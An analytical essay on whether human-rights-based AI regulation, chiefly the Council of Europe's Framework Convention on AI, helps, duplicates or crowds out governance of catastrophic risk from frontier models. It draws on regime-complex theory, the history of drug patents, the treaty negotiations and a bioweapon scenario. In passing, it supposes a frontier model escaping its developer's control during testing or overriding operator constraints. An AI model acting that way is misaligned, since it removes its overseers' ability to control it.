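# Human rights framing of AI regulation and the governance of catastrophic risks

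## The dispute, the terms and how to test it

Governments and international organisations regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly to protect human rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A rights-based instrument is a law, treaty or guideline whose stated purpose is to protect human rights from harm by AI. One example is the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Other rules address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal breakdown or lasting loss of human control. These rules concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments test such models through safety institutes. They also practise compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it, for example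 by restricting the export of advanced chips.

Both kinds of rule can draw on the same officials, experts, budgets and legislative time. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether rights-based instruments help to prevent catastrophe, duplicate other work, or crowd it out. One approach crowds out another when it leaves the other with less attention, money, staff, negotiating time or legal scope than it would otherwise have had. Each camp has accused the other of some version of this.

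### The opposed complaints

A group of human rights advocates set out one side of the dispute in Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*. They argue that excitement over generative AI moved the debate away from harms that people already suffer and towards "so-called 'existential risk'". Their examples of present harm include welfare algorithms that threaten access to public services, facial recognition in public places and the reported use of AI to identify targets in Gaza. They call AI safety, as people now use the term, a distraction from AI's unequal effects on different groups. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and the advocates find it ironic that many of its signatories build those systems themselves.

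Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, also argue that large technology companies were steering discussion away from the damage their products do now and towards more speculative dangers, and that this succeeded in framing the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. But a change in a summit's focus does not by itself mean that people lost protection. The advocates in Just Security say recent AI laws exempt some of the most harmful uses partly because of national security and a sense that widespread AI is inevitable, neither of which has much to do with talk of extinction.

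People whose main concern is catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that rights-based rules miss extreme risks and use up political effort that could go towards preventing them. They include scholars with a "long-termist" outlook, who focus on threats to humanity's survival. Some industry leaders agree with them that special institutions are needed. In spring 2023 the OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

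The charge that existing rules miss extreme risks has some direct support. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found no clear coverage in international law for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The charge about wasted effort has less support. The same scholars warn that institution-building can dilute "scarce political attention", but they aim the warning at plans for one central AI body and do not mention rights law. Their argument suggests how crowding out could happen but provides no evidence that it has.

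Some people reject the choice between a human rights framing and a focus on catastrophic risks. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, took the possibility of uncontrolled AI seriously, noting that some scientists rank it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It wanted human rights at the centre of the response and listed standards that governments and companies could use immediately, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The article doesn't explain how any of those standards would make a loss of control less likely.

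States have divided along similar lines. Roberts and colleagues observed in 2024 that Britain gave more weight to long-term safety, while the European Union (EU) concentrated on existing harms.

### Two ways of regulating

A rights-based instrument needs a rights holder, a duty bearer and a remedy. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system for detecting mistaken social security payments, the people wrongly billed held the rights, the government bore the duty, and the cancellation of 400,000 debts was at least part of the remedy. In such a case, a court or regulator can ask whether the interference with those rights had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary and proportionate. The contributors to Just Security want AI law to apply these tests, require companies to assess effects on human rights throughout a system's life, and provide for liability before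 courts or oversight bodies.

Governance of catastrophic risk starts from the technology. Regulators set a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a measured capability, and attach duties to any model that crosses it. Testers look for dangerous abilities before release, and if the danger is great enough, the authorities may deny access to the model or to the chips it needs. The usual template is the nuclear system, in which the IAEA sets standards, monitors compliance and controls access to materials. These measures have to work before there are any victims. Nobody could bring a claim after human extinction, and a court would struggle to identify whose right a developer had violated by taking a one in a thousand risk of disaster.

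The human rights and catastrophic risk approaches differ in emphasis. Impact assessments take place before deployment, and under human rights law states have positive obligations to protect people as well as a duty not to harm them. But the two approaches lead regulators to focus on different systems. Simple welfare software can ruin thousands of households even though it falls far below any threshold for frontier models. A frontier model might pass every test for discrimination and still help someone make a biological weapon.

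### Overlapping institutions without a referee

Political scientists have studied similar overlaps in other fields. They define a regime as a set of rules, norms and decision-making procedures that states accept in some area, often with a treaty or organisation at its core. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor objected that scholars studied regimes in isolation. They examined the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes, to which at least five sets of international rules applied, from a convention on plant breeders' rights to the patent rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each set had its own membership and timetable. They called such a collection a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

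Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, restated the definition and defended the word "nonhierarchical" against colleagues who wanted to drop it. Within a country, a court, legislature or election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules prevails, but there is no agreed way to do this between countries. An article of the UN Charter places it above other treaties, a separate doctrine places certain basic principles above all other law, and the EU's Court of Justice ranks EU law and human rights obligations above conflicting international rules. Nobody has the accepted authority to rank these claims. A decision in one institution can therefore be revised in another, and everyone involved plans with that in mind.

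Raustiala and Victor expected that in a regime complex, existing rules would shape new ones and actors would look for the forum that suited them. They expected contradictions to appear at the "joints" between agreements, where negotiators would insert clauses to keep the regimes apart. They also expected states to write broad rules and work out their meaning in practice.

Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) distinguishes, by purpose, several ways of seeking a favourable forum. Forum shopping means choosing, from the institutions that could handle a matter, the one most likely to give the result one wants. Governments have done this with election monitors, picking those they expected to judge them most favourably. Regime shifting is more ambitious because it moves rule-making to another institution to change the rules themselves. An actor can also create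 strategic inconsistency by writing a contradictory rule in a parallel body, so that it can later choose which rule to obey.

Overlap between institutions can do damage even when nobody plans it. Two bodies may repeat the same work while a problem that is not clearly the responsibility of either goes unaddressed. Governments can take credit for joining an institution and then blame it for failing, and the institutions can blame each other. Attending every meeting is expensive, which favours rich states and large companies. But several institutions can also divide the labour, try different methods and make progress in one place when talks stall in another. They are also harder to disable because, as Cihon and colleagues point out, a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts break at once.

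Alter and Raustiala conclude from fifteen years of this research that regime complexity does not always have the same effect. Some scholars find that it strengthens powerful states, which can threaten to leave one venue for another. Others find that weaker states and campaign groups have used it to renegotiate agreements that had gone against them.

### How drug patents moved between regimes

The dispute over patents on medicines is the best-known case of a human rights body joining an argument that began elsewhere. Before 1994, many developing countries granted no patents on medicines. That year, states adopted the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) as part of the new WTO framework. It required members to protect pharmaceutical inventions for 20 years, though the least developed countries later obtained an exemption. TRIPS itself resulted from a change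 of venue. Developed states had resisted efforts to address the subject in the UN's trade and development conference, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then moved it into the trade regime, over the protests of developing countries.

After losing in the WTO, developing countries and their allies then made the same kind of move in reverse. They took patent questions to institutions concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, obtained statements there that balanced patents against other goals, and brought those statements back into the trade talks. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, treats this as a leading example of regime shifting.

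The sequence is fairly clear for health. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved that public health interests should be "paramount" in pharmaceutical policy and asked the WHO to assess what trade agreements meant for health. According to *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines*, the resolution gave health advocates a place in trade negotiations. Activists confronted World Trade Organization (WTO) ministers in Seattle the same year. In 2000 the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights described providing essential drugs as a core obligation of states. In 2001 WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, confirming that governments may issue compulsory licences, which allow someone to make or import a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent.

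The UN Human Rights Council later passed a series of resolutions that treated access to medicines as part of the right to health. Syam (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council Resolutions on Access to Medicines*, reviewed almost twenty years of this work and found that it had strengthened the legal and moral case for using the exceptions in TRIPS but had changed little in practice. The resolutions are not binding, and they left in place the obstacles that stopped governments from acting, such as pressure from powerful states, stricter patent clauses in other trade deals and a shortage of manufacturing capacity. Several recent resolutions also reaffirm the value of patent protection, which Syam thinks weakens their message.

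Figures on actual use look more encouraging, but they are compatible with Syam's verdict. *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* counts 199 reported uses of the exceptions between 2001 and 2024, of which 149 were compulsory licences. Governments or other applicants carried through 91 of those licences. Another 15 lapsed because the company offered a discount or a donation, so even an abandoned licence could lower a price. The figures show that states used the exceptions, but they cannot separate the influence of the Human Rights Council from that of the WHO, the activists or the Doha Declaration.

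The shift mattered most when its results returned to the trade regime, which had the binding rules. Health and human rights bodies supplied arguments, expertise and legitimacy, and nothing in this history suggests that they drew effort away from the WTO. The parallel with AI is limited, though, because every institution in the drug dispute was arguing about the same thing, patents on medicines. A rights treaty and a testing regime for frontier models may address different subjects, in which case they could coexist for years without influencing each other.

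### AI and the choice between one body and many

In 2023, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues described the rules on AI as a regime complex in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They drew on a Council of Europe inventory that attributed 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. They left it to future research to establish whether forum shopping and legal inconsistency, which the label might imply, were important features of AI governance.

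Roberts and colleagues call the complex weak. A few institutions build on each other's work, as the G7 group of rich democracies did when its process on advanced AI drew on material from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but most work separately. Some of that separation is harmless, since coordinating talks on autonomous weapons with business standards would achieve little. They see more trouble in technical standards, where at least four international bodies are active and companies can choose the one that suits them best. That makes forum shopping possible, but proving that it happens would require identifying a company that did this and the stricter standard it avoided.

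Much of the scholarly debate has been about whether to replace this arrangement with a single institution. Cihon and colleagues looked to the history of other regimes for guidance. A central body can have great influence; for example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Central bodies also spare poorer states and civil society groups from having to follow many forums, and they reduce contradictions like the one over hydrofluorocarbons. States encouraged the use of these chemicals under the Montreal Protocol because they do not deplete the ozone layer, even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and corrected the mistake only decades later.

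A central institution could also be too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Lobbyists would have only one institution to target. The institution would also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict obligations, since the states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept limits. Cihon and colleagues consider a badly designed central body worse than fragmentation, and they recommend watching whether existing institutions conflict, coordinate and fill gaps unprompted.

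Roberts and colleagues are more firmly against an IAEA for AI. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, helped by a consensus that nuclear weapons posed an existential danger, and they saw no equivalent consensus about AI. They add that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. That point is open to challenge, because Cihon and colleagues describe the supply of computing power as highly concentrated, and compute governance depends on that concentration. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing institutions and improve the links between them.

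Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick reach a similar position by asking what the institutions would be for. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they identify four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing benefits, and protecting collective security, including by preparing for existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Different groups of states could perform each function. They want the whole system to respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so their design covers both rights and catastrophic risks. They also warn of gaps, redundancy and forum shopping, and think strategic rivals such as the United States and China are especially likely to set up competing bodies.

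The choice between one institution and many affects the dispute over human rights and catastrophic risk. In a single institution, the two causes would compete for one mandate and budget. With several, each cause could have its own institution, but there is a risk that none would cover frontier models. Cihon and colleagues mention intermediate designs, in which a central body handles only high-risk applications or computing hardware and existing organisations keep responsibility for rights questions. Whatever states choose may not stay suitable for long. Matthijs Maas argues in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press) that institutions must cope with changes in how people use AI, changes that AI causes in international law, and political change in the regime complex itself.

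### Five questions and a missing comparison

Evidence from a particular law, treaty or institution can distinguish help from duplication and crowding out if it answers five questions.

1. Do the instruments cover the same models, firms and harms? Duplication requires overlap on all three. Two laws may bind the same company while one concerns its recruitment software and the other its frontier model.
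2. Did resources or legal scope move from one to the other? This is the direct test of crowding out. Relevant evidence would include reassigned staff, a reallocated budget, or a clause on extreme risk that negotiators gave up to secure one on rights. The movement could equally run the other way.
3. Did anyone choose a venue to escape a stricter one? An actor's presence in a weak forum is poor evidence of forum shopping if no stricter forum was available.
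4. Does the text reach extreme harms? A treaty may cover them in general words, exclude them through an exemption for national security, or leave them to later interpretation.
5. Did the rights instrument supply something that risk governance used? Possible contributions include a definition, a reporting duty, a legal basis for inspection or a group of trained officials. Compatible aims are too little to count as help.

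The second question is the hardest to answer, because two things that happen together need not be connected. Suppose a government ratifies a rights treaty on AI and, in the same year, abandons a plan to test frontier models. The treaty may have taken up the responsible ministry's time. But a new government may have opposed testing, companies may have lobbied against it, or ministers may have feared falling behind a rival. Fear of falling behind is a serious alternative explanation in international cases. Roberts and colleagues regard strategic competition as a main barrier to cooperation on AI, and they report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. An agreement on catastrophic risk might have failed in those conditions even without a rights treaty.

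Growth in both fields also does not prove that they support each other. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew attention to both discrimination and human extinction, and could have increased work on both without either field helping the other.

Alter and Meunier dealt with this problem by asking their symposium's contributors what would probably have happened if the parallel institutions had not existed. For AI, a convincing answer would need a specific proposal on catastrophic risk that had real backing before the rights instrument was introduced. It would also need a resource that both required and that was hard to expand, such as a small team of technical experts or the last weeks of a negotiation. Records from the time should show that the resource was diverted to the rights instrument and that this set the proposal back. A comparison would also help, ideally with a similar country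 or organisation that faced the same pressures but adopted no rights instrument, although few such pairs exist.

Some kinds of crowding out are easier to detect than others. A loss of legal scope is often visible because successive drafts of a treaty show what negotiators removed and when. Where governments publish budgets and staff lists, these help to track shifts in money and staff. Attention is much harder to track. Survey experiments can measure whether hearing about one danger makes members of the public care less about another, but a minister's diary doesn't show how the minister would otherwise have spent the time.

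## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights

The Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. States negotiated it in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries on other continents have joined its treaties on cybercrime and data protection, and its members hoped the AI treaty would reach as far. The treaty is a useful test of the crowding-out charge because the talks lasted for years and involved the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, and a treaty on frontier models would probably need their cooperation too.

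*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks from documents and seven interviews. The interviewees were two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a government participant, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. Because there were so few interviewees, some claims about what a delegation wanted rest on one or two people's recollections.

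### From study group to treaty

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, its decision-making body, made AI a priority in July 2019. In September it set up a committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In December 2020 that committee recommended a new binding convention rather than a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. A public consultation in 2021 drew 260 responses. Most favoured binding rules, but they disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strictly to monitor governments. A second committee took over in January 2022, and in June the ministers instructed it to negotiate a treaty.

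The talks then stalled because the European Commission, which was steering the AI Act through the EU's legislature, did not want a treaty that contradicted the Act. Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022. Both the Commission's representative and the civil society participant told Hoxtell this, so it is one of the study's better supported claims. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The committee finished in March 2024, the ministers adopted the text on 17 May, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

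The negotiators' main choice was between a detailed treaty and one that many states would join. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, preferred wide membership. They gave up little at home, since the AI Act would impose stricter rules on them anyway. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, also pressed for flexible wording. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, defended the result in an essay for Chatham House. He argued that Europe could not simply transfer a system built around its own human rights court to the rest of the world, and that more countries could join a more flexible treaty.

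Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch feared that the treaty would be a declaration of principles with little binding force. They won some changes, including a requirement to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But governments kept them out of the group that drafted the articles. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* attributes their exclusion to a request from the United States. Hoxtell found that Britain and some EU governments also wanted confidential drafting, and that the European Commission gave way after first favouring a more open process.

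### Companies, national security and research

The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them by default and let states opt out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only in states that opted in. American negotiators said they could sign only on those terms. The Biden administration could offer little more because Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the president's AI executive order applied largely to federal agencies.

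The outcome was close to the American position. Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges states to apply the whole text to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare its choice, a requirement the Commission secured.

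Hoxtell describes this arrangement as an opt-in and Javadi calls it an opt-out. Neither label quite fits, because a state that declines to apply the full obligations must still address the risks that companies create, though it need not do much. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough. The report adds that the drafters expect states to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

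The two sides reversed positions on AI used for national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU side had it excluded. According to Hoxtell's civil society participant, one American aim was to keep out states such as China, which might one day seek to join but would then have to accept human rights limits on their security services. American officials also argued that democracies should not excuse themselves from a standard they wanted to spread. This second motive is better established, because the government participant described it too. EU governments had insisted during work on the AI Act that security was a national responsibility, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually accepted the exemption.

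Article 3 therefore allows states to exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. Civil society groups had argued for that condition. A separate paragraph excludes national defence from the treaty altogether, using language from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

Whether to cover research was a smaller dispute, but it matters more for frontier models. Civil society groups wanted obligations to apply from the design stage, because otherwise developers could build harmful systems without scrutiny. Officials replied that strict rules would stifle innovation and that the risks arise when people use a system. That argument is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants, but less convincing for a model that someone could steal before its release or that could escape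 its developer's control during testing. The negotiators agreed on text that covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement, but exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Articles that could apply to a frontier model

Frontier models fit the treaty's definition of an AI system, although none of its 36 articles mentions them, computing power or weapons. The drafters took the definition from the OECD, and it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under Article 1, states must also match their measures to the severity and probability of harm. A government could therefore justify much heavier duties for a model that might contribute to mass death than for a recruitment tool.

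Article 12 requires states to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI systems. These measures may include rules on quality and security. The treaty's explanatory report mentions robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, and says developers should treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life. These are also goals of frontier safety work, but the article sets no testable standard for models.

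Article 13, on safe innovation, is weaker. It calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. The explanatory report suggests regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's oversight, and notes that developers can deal with some risks only at the design stage. A government could use such an environment to look for dangerous capabilities, but the article does not require this.

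Article 16 is the treaty's most useful provision for catastrophic risk, because a regulator of frontier models would want most of what it requires. States must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must take account of the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant modifications. The explanatory report adds that assessors should consider how long harm would last and whether it could be reversed, and that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

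Article 16 also requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state is only required to make the assessment, and it decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and suggests first looking for other ways to reduce the danger. Because the article refers to "certain uses", it suits a ban on, for example, a type of surveillance. A state that wanted to halt the development of a model, whatever its use, would need to rely on some other law.

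The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control over AI in its comments on procedural safeguards. The report recommends human oversight where AI takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. Where appropriate, this should include operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that responds to its human operator. AI safety researchers want frontier models to have the same properties, but the report is not binding and recommends them to protect people affected by such decisions.

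States must also set up or designate independent bodies to oversee compliance, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. They must exchange relevant information about serious risks as appropriate. This duty applies despite the treaty's research exemption, so it could give governments a reason to warn one another about a risk that a laboratory discovers in a system before its release.

### HUDERIA, the assessment method

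Article 16 does not prescribe a way of assessing risk. To fill that gap, the Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, developed a method known as HUDERIA, from the words human rights, democracy, rule of law and impact assessment. The negotiating committee published it in November 2024. It is voluntary, and governments and companies can use it even in states that have not signed the treaty. The method has four parts:

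1. Context-based risk analysis. The assessors describe the system, its purpose and the setting in which people will use it. They look for risk factors in its design and deployment, list the rights and institutions it could affect, and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment.
2. Stakeholder engagement. They identify the people the system may affect, particularly vulnerable groups, and consult them. The answers can reveal harms that the developers missed.
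3. Risk and impact assessment. They examine each potential harm more closely, judging how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, how far anyone could reverse it and how probable it is.
4. Mitigation planning. They choose measures to avoid or reduce the harms, starting with the gravest, assign responsibility for carrying them out and arrange remedies for people who suffer harm anyway.

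The assessors then repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change. This procedure is sensible for a system that allocates welfare payments, because the setting is known and officials can speak to claimants. A frontier model, however, has thousands of possible settings, and nobody can convene the people whom a pandemic might kill. The third part does give weight to widespread and irreversible harm, which would move a biological attack towards the top of the list even at a low probability. But the assessors would need evidence about what the model can do, which requires specialised capability tests from outside HUDERIA.

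The method is at an early stage of use. The Council of Europe has run pilots with members and observers, and a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. Hoxtell reports that some smaller states have already used the method for guidance, but funding for further training was uncertain. The trainees learned to assess effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law, and some of that skill might transfer to assessing frontier models. So far there is no sign that a safety institute has drawn on it.

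### Signatures, declarations and the missing ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites wrongly say that it took effect in 2025. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău.

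The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member, so the treaty needed four more, including three from members. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last required ratification. Even if all four had arrived the day after that database entry, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

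Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members outside the EU, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay signed from outside the Council, and the EU signed for its 27 members. Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America, and no African state has signed. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 GPPi policy brief, Hoxtell judged it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify the treaty under the Trump administration and warned that other states might follow its lead.

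Only three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies, and their answers differ:

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Approach to private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |
| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU |

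The other signatories can wait until they ratify to choose, and any state can change its declaration later. The EU's declaration adds little to companies' existing obligations, since it relies on a law the EU had adopted two years earlier. Norway's declaration formally goes further because it accepts the full obligations without tying them to one statute. Ukraine has not committed to an approach.

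### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company with no government contract is training a general-purpose assistant, and the model becomes able to give a person with little scientific background real help in making a biological weapon.

If the company works in the United States or China, the treaty does not require that country's government to act, because the United States has signed but not ratified it and China has done neither. Suppose instead that the treaty is in force and the company works in a state that has ratified it and, like Norway, applies its full obligations to the private sector.

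During training, the model is probably exempt from the treaty as research, because nobody outside the company can use it yet. The treaty could still apply if a test itself endangered people. A closed set of questions about pathogens probably would not, but a trial in which the model placed real orders for biological material might. Otherwise, the treaty does not require the government to find out what the model can do, limit further training or make the company protect the model from theft. The text is also somewhat unclear about whether a system is "available for use" once the company's own staff rely on it.

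The legal position changes when the company prepares to release the model. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, systems resulting from exempt research must in principle comply once they become available, including in their design and development. The state would need rules requiring someone to assess the model and, where appropriate, test it before first use. A biological attack would plainly have a severe impact on human rights. The company could point out that Article 16 calls for attention to a system's intended use and that the model is not intended for such attacks, but the article also covers potential impacts, which could include those from foreseeable misuse.

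The treaty does not specify which tests to run, how dangerous a result must be before a company has to withhold a model, or who makes that decision. A state could ban the use of AI to design weapons, but a terrorist would ignore the ban. To stop the release of a dangerous model, the government would have to use its own law, which the treaty permits because it allows states to give wider protection than it requires. If the company published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, the government could not recall them later.

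A state that had followed Ukraine's approach would have still more freedom. It might count the company's voluntary promise to test for biological risks as an appropriate measure. A defence ministry's own model would fall outside the treaty, and a state could also leave out a model built for its intelligence service. But the explanatory report keeps "dual use" systems within scope where their intended purpose is unrelated to national security, so the company could not avoid the treaty just because an army might want to use its assistant.

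The treaty therefore overlaps with frontier regulation only in the assessment of models before and after release. The overlap is too small to count as duplication, because the treaty has no capability threshold, no testing body of its own and no control over chips or training. A government that already wanted to regulate frontier models could cite Article 16 in support, but a reluctant government could comply with the treaty while doing very little about them.

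### Whether the talks displaced a treaty on extreme risks

It is hard to find a rival proposal that the Council of Europe treaty could have crowded out. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) surveys earlier ideas for treaties against extreme risks from AI. One, from 2015, was for an "AI development convention" with strict safety rules for certain kinds of work. Others would have imposed moratoria on particular types of system or dealt with several dangerous technologies together. These ideas came from scholars and research groups, and none was a government proposal with a negotiating mandate that the Council of Europe's talks could have taken over.

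The positions governments took in Strasbourg make it unlikely that, without those talks, some of them would have begun work on a frontier treaty in 2023, when extreme risks rose up the diplomatic agenda. The United States could not accept binding rules for private companies, which build most frontier models. EU governments would not let the Commission negotiate on national security, which any serious agreement about dangerous models would have to address. These obstacles weakened the rights treaty and would have been at least as serious for a treaty on catastrophic risk.

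In 2024, Javadi drew a similar lesson about a possible UN treaty. He argued that if mostly like-minded states found it this hard to agree on binding rules, agreement would be harder still in a forum that included governments with opposed worldviews. This evidence is indirect because he was not asking about crowding out, but it suggests that rivalry between powerful states is enough to explain the missing treaty.

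The argument that the talks left too few negotiators for other work is also weak. The delay that Hoxtell documents arose because the Commission lacked a mandate, which was due to the AI Act. In the autumn of 2023, many of the same governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists both among the texts that negotiators took into account or drew inspiration from. Governments could evidently pursue a rights treaty and voluntary safety commitments in the same months, though some officials may have been overstretched.

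The treaty would have been more useful against catastrophic risk if it had automatically covered companies, imposed duties during research, and covered national security. Negotiators weakened or gave up each of these provisions to gain more signatures and protect their domestic policies, not in exchange for stronger rights. The human rights groups at the negotiations argued for wider coverage on all three points. In this negotiation, people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe had an interest in the same clauses.

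The treaty could still hinder later agreements on AI. Hoxtell's civil society interviewee recalled that the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention prompted a weaker parallel effort at the UN, as states that disliked strict standards tried to dilute them. A similar effort on AI would complicate any global agreement, including one on frontier models. A government might also present its signature as proof that it had dealt with AI and then resist further commitments, although no government is known to have used the treaty this way. The GPPi brief is more concerned that the growing emphasis on competitiveness and security could make the rights treaty itself seem peripheral or outdated.

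### Whether it could carry a protocol on frontier models

The word "framework" in the treaty's name suggests that it could help by serving as a basis for later agreements. In international law, states usually begin a framework convention by agreeing on objectives and general obligations, and they create a conference of the parties and a secretariat to continue the work. They then settle the details in further agreements known as protocols. Villalobos and Maas examine whether this method would suit AI better than separate treaties on single issues.

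One advantage they see is that states that disagree about details can still agree on a general text and postpone specific rules until they know more about the technology. A single framework could also unite governments that might otherwise form rival blocs, with one treaty on model safety among American allies and another on sharing the benefits of AI among countries that feel excluded. One of its protocols could cover safety and model evaluation.

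The main drawback of a framework convention is delay. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent convention on the ozone layer, but the Paris Agreement did so twenty-two years after the UN climate convention. That may be too slow for governing frontier AI. Governments may also treat the framework's vague obligations as sufficient. States often settle for a framework because they are deadlocked, in which case they are likely to deadlock again over the protocol.

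Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The first treaty would set firm rules where states already agree. These might include a ban on certain highly advanced systems that could plan far ahead, might not share human goals or would be very easy to misuse. The treaty would also list the protocols states must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and provide for verification from the start. It could offer economic rewards, such as market access for states that met its risk management standards.

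They propose a new treaty, separate from the Council of Europe's, though the two share a name. They think the existing treaty focuses less on risks from advanced models, mostly repeats obligations that states already have, and leaves large gaps through its exemptions, so their proposal is partly a criticism of it. Even so, the Council of Europe's treaty has some of the machinery that a protocol would need.

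Under the treaty's preamble, "further instruments" may supplement it to address specific issues. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, which would consider additions and amendments, and according to the explanatory report, states are expected to make major changes through amending protocols. The GPPi brief suggests that the conference could eventually get the power to adopt additional protocols itself, to fill gaps that new technologies reveal. A protocol on frontier models could then require tests for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for those capabilities and oblige developers to report serious incidents. It could use the treaty's definition of AI, its reporting system and the national oversight bodies that parties must already have.

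The treaty could legally be extended, but this would be difficult. The Conference of the Parties cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, and the text neither lists protocols nor sets a timetable for negotiating them. An ordinary amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government could block it. A separate protocol for willing states would avoid that veto, but it would have to reverse the research exemption, since rules that applied only from release would not cover training. Military models would be harder to cover because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, and a protocol could not easily change that.

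The treaty's purpose would be less of an obstacle to a protocol on frontier AI. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers only AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a model that could help to kill large numbers of people clearly qualifies. Negotiators could present the protocol as a detailed application of Article 16. They would need technical staff, and the Council of Europe may struggle to pay for them because its budget has been under pressure since it expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

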